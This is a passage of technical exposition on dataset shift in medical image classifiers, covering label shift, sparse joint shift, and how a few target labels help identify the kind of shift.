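In the paper's formal definition of label shift, p(y|x) stays fixed, but this must be an error for p(x|y), because the method of estimating prevalence depends on p(x|y) staying fixed.

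### Where the identification can fail

The prevalence estimate assumes label shift even when the images have changed in other ways. In the example of the new scanner that looks like an outbreak, the classifier flags 26% of patients, and the label shift formula gives a prevalence of 22.9% instead of the true 10%. If the analyst resamples the source to 22.9% ill patients, the classifier flags 26% of the source too, since the estimate was chosen to produce this match. The features still differ because of the scanner. If the method compared only the share of flagged patients, it would report a mixed shift, although prevalence had not changed.

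The real method compares the whole distribution of the classifier's probabilities, so it can avoid this error if the scanner affects them differently than an outbreak would. However, published evidence about such cases is limited. Output tests detected few scanner shifts in mammography and less than 5% of changes in patients' sex on chest X-rays. In most of those trials, the outputs had not changed enough for the method to mistake the shift for a change in prevalence. A scanner that strongly affects the outputs is harder to identify and more likely to cause wrong diagnoses.

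Roschewitz and colleagues created all the shifts by resampling existing images. Resampling by disease keeps p(x|y) fixed, as the prevalence estimate requires. The scanner shifts changed only the proportions of scanners already in the dataset, so the experiments do not show how the method would respond to a new scanner.

The method cannot report Y|X shift. If doctors change the criteria for a disease and the images stay the same, it should report no shift. If the images change too, it may report covariate shift without testing whether p(y|x) stayed fixed. In the example, the new scanner changed p(y|x) even though prevalence stayed the same. A report of covariate shift means only that a change in prevalence does not explain the change in the images, and it does not justify weighting by q(x)/p(x).

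### Sparse joint shift

A different assumption makes some mixed shifts identifiable without target labels. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, proposed sparse joint shift, in which the label and a few inputs may change together in any way. The distribution of the remaining inputs, given the label and those few inputs, must stay fixed:

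q(other inputs | changed inputs, y) = p(other inputs | changed inputs, y)

Suppose the changed input is a record of which scanner took each image. The classifier flags 80% of ill patients on either scanner. It flags 10% of healthy patients on the old scanner and 20% on the new one. The new scanner took 10% of the source images and 90% of the target images. In the target, the classifier flags 17% of patients on the old scanner and 26% on the new one.

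Within each scanner, the shift is a label shift, so the analyst can apply the confusion-matrix formula to each scanner separately. The estimated prevalence is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10% on the old scanner and (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 10% on the new one. An analyst who ignored the scanner would use an average false positive rate of 11% and estimate a prevalence of about 20%.

Label shift is the special case of sparse joint shift in which no inputs are in the changed group. Tasche shows that covariate shift and sparse joint shift can occur together but that neither implies the other. He expects sparse joint shift to be identifiable in most cases. By contrast, if we assume only that q(x, y)/p(x, y) is a function of x times a function of y, then with two classes any prevalence fits the unlabelled data.

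Identification fails if the changed inputs contain all the information about the label. The other inputs then look the same for ill and healthy patients, so they can't be used to estimate the new class proportions. The source must also contain labelled examples of the changed inputs, which rules out a scanner that the hospital has just bought.

If the analyst does not know which inputs changed, an algorithm has to search for them. Chen and colleagues developed SEES, which does this and also estimates the model's performance on the target data. They report that its errors are much smaller than those of existing methods when both inputs and labels shift. In *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023), Tasche identified inconsistencies in their algorithms that could prevent them from finding the best solution, and suggested improvements. The sparsity assumption suits tables better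 than raw images, because a new scanner may change thousands of pixels but only one entry in a patient's record.

### What a few target labels add

A small labelled sample can show which kind of shift occurred, even when no amount of unlabelled data could. In the scanner example, 31% of flagged patients are ill if only the scanner changed, and 70% are ill if only prevalence rose. Suppose the hospital confirms the diagnoses of 20 randomly chosen flagged patients and concludes that prevalence rose if at least 11 are ill. Whichever explanation is true, this rule is wrong less than 5% of the time.

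The same labels also help with mixtures. If the classifier still flags 80% of ill patients, the prevalence is 0.26/0.80 times the share of flagged patients who are ill. When the true prevalence is 10%, the hospital can estimate it to within about 7 percentage points with 95% confidence from 20 labels, and to within about 3 from 100. To check the 80% figure, the hospital would have to label some unflagged patients too.

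A general test for changes in p(y|x) needs more labels because it does not start with a short list of possible explanations. Hu and Lei's test, using logistic regression and 200 labelled target examples, detected a change in 32 to 75% of trials when the outcome rose by half the standard deviation of its noise. The detection rate depended on the number of source examples.

Unlabelled data can help when labels are scarce. Hu and Lei suggest estimating q(x)/p(x) from unlabelled target examples and saving the labelled ones for the classifier that also takes the label as input. Maia Polo and colleagues first train a domain classifier on the inputs alone, then train a second classifier on the first one's single output and the label. The second classifier then learns from only two numbers per example instead of a whole image, and this step does not increase the false-alarm rate.
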